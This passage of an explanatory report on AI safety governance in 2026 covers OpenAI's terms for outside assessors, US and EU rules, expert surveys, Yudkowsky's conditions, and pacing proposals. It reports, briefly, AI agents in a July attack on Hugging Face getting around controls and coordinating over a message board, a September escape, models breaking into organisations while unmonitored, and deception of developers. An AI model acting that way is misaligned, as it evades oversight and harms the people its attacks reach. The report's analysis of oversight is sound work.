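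The team will get selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring records and computing power for its own tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), this access covers only the models, periods and questions that Apollo and OpenAI have agreed on. OpenAI can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, or because it is technically difficult to provide.

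Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects what readers can judge.

The rules on conversations are stricter. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Without this right, OpenAI could bury a finding by saying nothing, and readers wouldn't know that anything was missing. They still can't tell whether the missing information is trivial or alarming.

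OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This was one of seven principles it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is reasonable for a security flaw, since publishing an open route out of a network would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives people, which outsiders might want to know before the model's release.

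### Does the access match Altman's pledge?

The November terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI's staff can give its models access to Slack, so a model may be able to read internal discussions that its assessors cannot.

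OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It admits in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and has set different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its description of the terms matches what Apollo published.

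Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. All three were closely involved in METR's investigation of the July attack, and OpenAI said it dismissed them over how they had shared information during outside safety work. They have reason to be angry with the company, but they also know better than most people what it could have shown an assessor. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees will probably now be more careful about what they tell Apollo.

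Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening, since nothing forced OpenAI to accept them, and he thinks the four organisations are good choices. His most important criticism is that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the evaluators' main job in Amodei's proposal. An assessor with that job could ask why the on-call staff let the June run continue, or whether every research job has an approved safety case.

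On the scale by Brundage and colleagues, Apollo's assessment falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It lasts months and includes training data and logs, but interviews are restricted and there is no sign of access to records of how leaders made decisions. Evaluators can still answer a specific question better with a narrow study than with a broad one, and METR's freedom to choose what to look for within OpenAI's largest run is a strength.

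Anthropic has promised fuller access than OpenAI, but that alone doesn't make its arrangement better. OpenAI has attracted more criticism partly because its assessors published terms that people could criticise. Outside work at Anthropic has already produced at least one uncomfortable result. According to NPR, a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own development led to calls for new regulation.

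### What the law requires

OpenAI can narrow Altman's pledge without breaking any law. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the assessments to a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

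The other main rules do have legal force, or soon will.

| Rule | Position in late 2026 | Main duties | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | How strict the framework has to be |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports | Much the same as SB 53 |
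| EU Code of Practice | In use since August 2025, a year before the EU's powers to impose fines were due to begin | Give regulators a safety framework and a report on each model, assess and reduce serious risks | How much risk is acceptable |

SB 53 gives the written policies new legal weight. A large developer must publish its framework, which has to cover internal use as well as release, and California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. But SaferAI's researchers point out that it remains unclear what counts as violating a framework full of phrases like "as appropriate". The law also gives a company a reason to promise less, since it could be fined for breaking any commitment it makes. The maximum fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the law's threshold of $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories.

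The law also lets companies revise their frameworks. They must publish any significant change, with their reasons, within 30 days. This prevents companies from weakening their rules without public notice, but the notice can come after the change.

The July attack shows how narrow the duty to report incidents is. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July agents were taking a hacking test. Lawyers could dispute whether that test was designed to provoke deception, but a company could plausibly conclude that it had nothing to report. California's suit against OpenAI relies instead on older laws against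 unfair competition and public nuisance.

New York came close to regulating outcomes. The bill that its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. The main differences are that New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates a new state office to oversee them.

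The EU Code comes closest to imposing a duty about outcomes. A company that signs it agrees to develop or use a model only if the serious risks are acceptable. However, the company sets its own test of acceptability, much as OpenAI's executives do for their safety cases. Signing is voluntary, although companies that don't sign must still meet the EU AI Act's duties another way. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is doubtful how far regulators could act over an internal model like the one in the July attack, which OpenAI never intended to sell.

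Almost all these duties therefore concern procedure. They require a company to write, follow and publish documents and to report certain events. None of these rules requires an official to approve a training run before it starts, whereas a British regulator has to accept an offshore operator's safety case.

Duties about outcomes come mostly from general law, such as the rules on nuisance, negligence and breaking into computers. A court can apply these even if the company followed its framework perfectly, so the company has a reason to prevent harm as well as comply with the framework. But courts mostly act after the harm has happened, and they can make a company pay only what it has. That works for damage on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but would do little about a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

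## What experts and laboratory staff think protocols can deliver

Regulators and auditors mostly check procedures, so people who want to know whether a protocol will still work for the next model often ask those who study or work in AI laboratories.

### What the surveys measured

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. In April and May 2023 they invited 92 people, mostly from AI companies, universities and non-profits, and 51 replied (55.4%). The respondents rated 50 statements from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement, and the mean rating was 1.39.

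| AGI companies should… | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| assess the risks of powerful models before deploying them | 1.9 |
| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| have and practise an emergency plan, such as switching systems off | 1.6 |
| contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.3 |
| register large training runs with an appropriate state body | 1.1 |
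| treat internal deployments much like external ones | 1.0 |

Some of this agreement comes from the wording. Someone who thinks models are already "sufficiently dangerous" and someone who thinks they won't be for decades can both strongly agree that companies should contain such models. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of their statements raised agreement, and they did not ask people for their reasons.

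Even with precise wording, the ratings would not measure how well the practices work. People can strongly agree that cars should have seat belts whether they think belts prevent half of all road deaths or a tenth. The respondents included Stuart Russell, who later co-wrote the case for demanding proofs or numerical bounds from developers, and staff at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They could all have endorsed all 50 practices and still disagreed about whether the practices together would be enough.

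The ratings are also a poor guide to priorities. Respondents put treating internal deployments like external ones near the bottom, yet the worst incidents of 2026 happened before the models were released. The respondents may have been right for 2023, when models could do little on their own.

Company staff gave higher average ratings than academics (1.54 against 1.16). Schuett and colleagues take this to mean that people closer to the technology support the practices more. But their test treated each person's answers to 50 statements as 50 independent opinions, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks. Company staff were less enthusiastic than the other respondents about pausing development (1.4 against 1.9), which would cost their employers a great deal, though this difference was not statistically significant.

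More recent surveys have not always asked about safeguards. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 people who described their work as AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17, but the questions were about research methods. Companies could ask their own staff about safeguards, but of the twelve policies that SaferAI scored in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only xAI's mentioned employee surveys, and those were about future AI capabilities.

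A more useful survey would collect forecasts from staff, such as the chance that a model will reach the internet without permission in the next year, and later compare them with what happened. One of the 2023 respondents similarly suggested that companies should publicly predict how often harmful incidents will occur. Checking such forecasts would show whose confidence deserves trust, at least for incidents that happen often enough to be counted.

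### Yudkowsky's six conditions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that any list of practices could be enough. In 2017 an AI researcher asked him what a good AGI project would need. His answer, published in 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, sets conditions for the whole organisation:

- **Trustworthy command.** Everyone with legal or practical control understands how hard and dangerous alignment is.
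- **Closure.** The project can keep its ideas and code to itself.
- **Operational security.** Even a major government could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort.
- **Commitment to the common good.** The leaders credibly put everyone's interests first, in both the short and the long term.
- **Alignment mindset.** Someone who can invent new alignment methods has technical control, and the whole staff expects the work to be extremely difficult.
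- **Resources.** The project can stay at least a year ahead of less cautious rivals, and preferably two.

Yudkowsky defines grades for each condition. For security, "token" means that strangers cannot wander through the building, while "adequate" requires servers cut off from outside networks and government-style vetting of staff. If two projects merge, the merged project gets the lower of their grades. In 2017 he thought OpenAI and DeepMind were both very far from adequate on alignment mindset.

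He considers that condition the hardest because nobody can write instructions for meeting it. He doubts that a brilliant programmer with only "ordinary paranoia" could succeed by following any written scheme for alignment. Some of the scheme's ideas will turn out to be wrong, and someone will have to notice this before a disaster and find new ideas instead of patching the old ones.

If Yudkowsky is right, a protocol can't be the main source of safety, because it is a set of written instructions. OpenAI's decision to let the June run continue gives his view some support, since staff already knew about the agents' message board. But a simple rule to stop the run after any unauthorised message between agents could have worked even if nobody understood what the agents were doing. Written rules can therefore do a good deal against dangers that someone has already thought of, but much less against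 the kind that worries Yudkowsky most.

He has since concluded that no current laboratory should go ahead, though he does not think the problem is insoluble. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* he writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in six months. He considers it too difficult at present to get a significant chance that anyone survives.

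### Thresholds, or a slower pace

OpenAI's leaders think companies can continue if they demonstrate adequate safeguards at each capability threshold. They made this proposal on 30 November 2026, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It builds on an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls for a limit on how far AI may surpass people, on the grounds that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if they could not understand it. That is a large concession from a company that relies more on alignment as a model moves towards release.

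OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

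According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model can therefore become more dangerous without predicting text any better. For instance, the training that made the main July model so persistent might hardly have changed its perplexity. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, since they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other evaluations, and it would probably have to rely mainly on the others.

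The proposed enforcement has become vaguer since 2023. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said the world would probably need an international authority to inspect the most capable systems and test whether they met safety standards. The new proposal names no such body and acknowledges that applying the standards will take "some degree of judgment". Altman calls it "a high-level idea", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

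Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that safeguards can catch up. He writes that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents will do. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

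Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. They can learn much from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He would also use the time for what he calls "operational excellence", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Operational excellence may be as valuable as new research, since configuration mistakes contributed to all three of the best-documented cases in 2026.

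In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He comes close to answering whether protocols can guarantee safety when he writes that nobody can reduce the risks to "precisely zero", but that the right choices can make them "very small", though he gives no figure.

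InfoCom reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which the company says is unrelated to any safety incident. This suggests that Amodei means what he says, though six weeks is far less than the year or two he wants.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during internal testing.

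### What staff have said

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". One early copy has 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

In an open letter, employees at the biggest AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the headline of CNN's report, Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstates their request. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the narrower request let people sign without agreeing on how serious the danger is or when to act.

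They did disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that no company would leave on its own. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter is good evidence that many staff want the option to slow down, but weak evidence of how many doubt their own company's safeguards, because signatories were not asked about this and colleagues who didn't sign may have disagreed or never seen the letter.

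Signing was also fairly safe, because OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and called for a pause. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Altman and Brockman replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI (Neowin, *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*). Resigning in protest shows sincerity, but the people who do it are not a representative sample of the staff.

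The most specific criticism has come from outside the companies. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in Washington on 29 September that models inside laboratories have not necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*, Fortune). He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents but did not name any.

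Chan and Manning had just published a paper with Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, so they have good contacts in the companies, but they don't work there. Both companies have confirmed their main point. OpenAI has admitted it about the July test, and Anthropic has said that its models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into three organisations. Neither admission establishes how often this happens.

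Admissions like these deserve more weight than the companies' general statements, because they concern facts that staff can check and that embarrass their employer. Staff know more than outsiders about the current model, but they have much less of an advantage in forecasting whether safeguards will hold against the next one, which nobody has observed.

A warning from a chief executive is harder to interpret. Calling its own product dangerous normally goes against a company's interests, but it also advertises how powerful the product is. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and experts and former officials interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years. OpenAI pointed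 to its pause in training, which is better evidence because it was expensive.

### What divides them

Much of the disagreement comes from how bad people think the worst outcome could be. Suppose a protocol cuts the chance of a disaster from 10% a year to 1%. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the expected loss falls from $100 million a year to $10 million, which a large company could pay. If it would kill everyone, a 1% chance each year adds up to a 26% chance over 30 years. People who agree on every fact about the protocol could therefore still disagree about whether the laboratory should stay open.

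Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, has a different objection to the focus on extinction. She told the Associated Press that it pushes aside existing dangers, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. A research protocol could work perfectly without reducing those dangers.

People also disagree about whether small failures will give warning of large ones. Amodei assumes they can, which is why he wants every company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Yudkowsky expects dangers that people must recognise before any damage occurs. So far the record fits Amodei better, since the July attack followed two months of smaller incidents and OpenAI detected the September escape much faster. But staff have also seen a warning and continued anyway, and a model that learned to hide its failures would give fewer warnings as it became more dangerous.

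The last disagreement is about rivals. Amodei does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States, and Anthropic's revised policy no longer commits it to pausing when competitors are close behind. Amodei hopes for coordination, but according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If rivals will carry on regardless, it may be better for a careful laboratory to work under an imperfect protocol than to leave the research to careless ones. The protocol is harder to defend if rivals would stop too, because stopping would then mean that nobody takes the risk.

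Yudkowsky also expects rivals to carry on, but he does not think this justifies a careful laboratory going ahead. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI Interventions*, he says that a handful of cooperating projects could not prevent somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone between three months and two years later. He thinks that being careful and in the lead helps only if a laboratory knows how to align its own system, and that nobody does.
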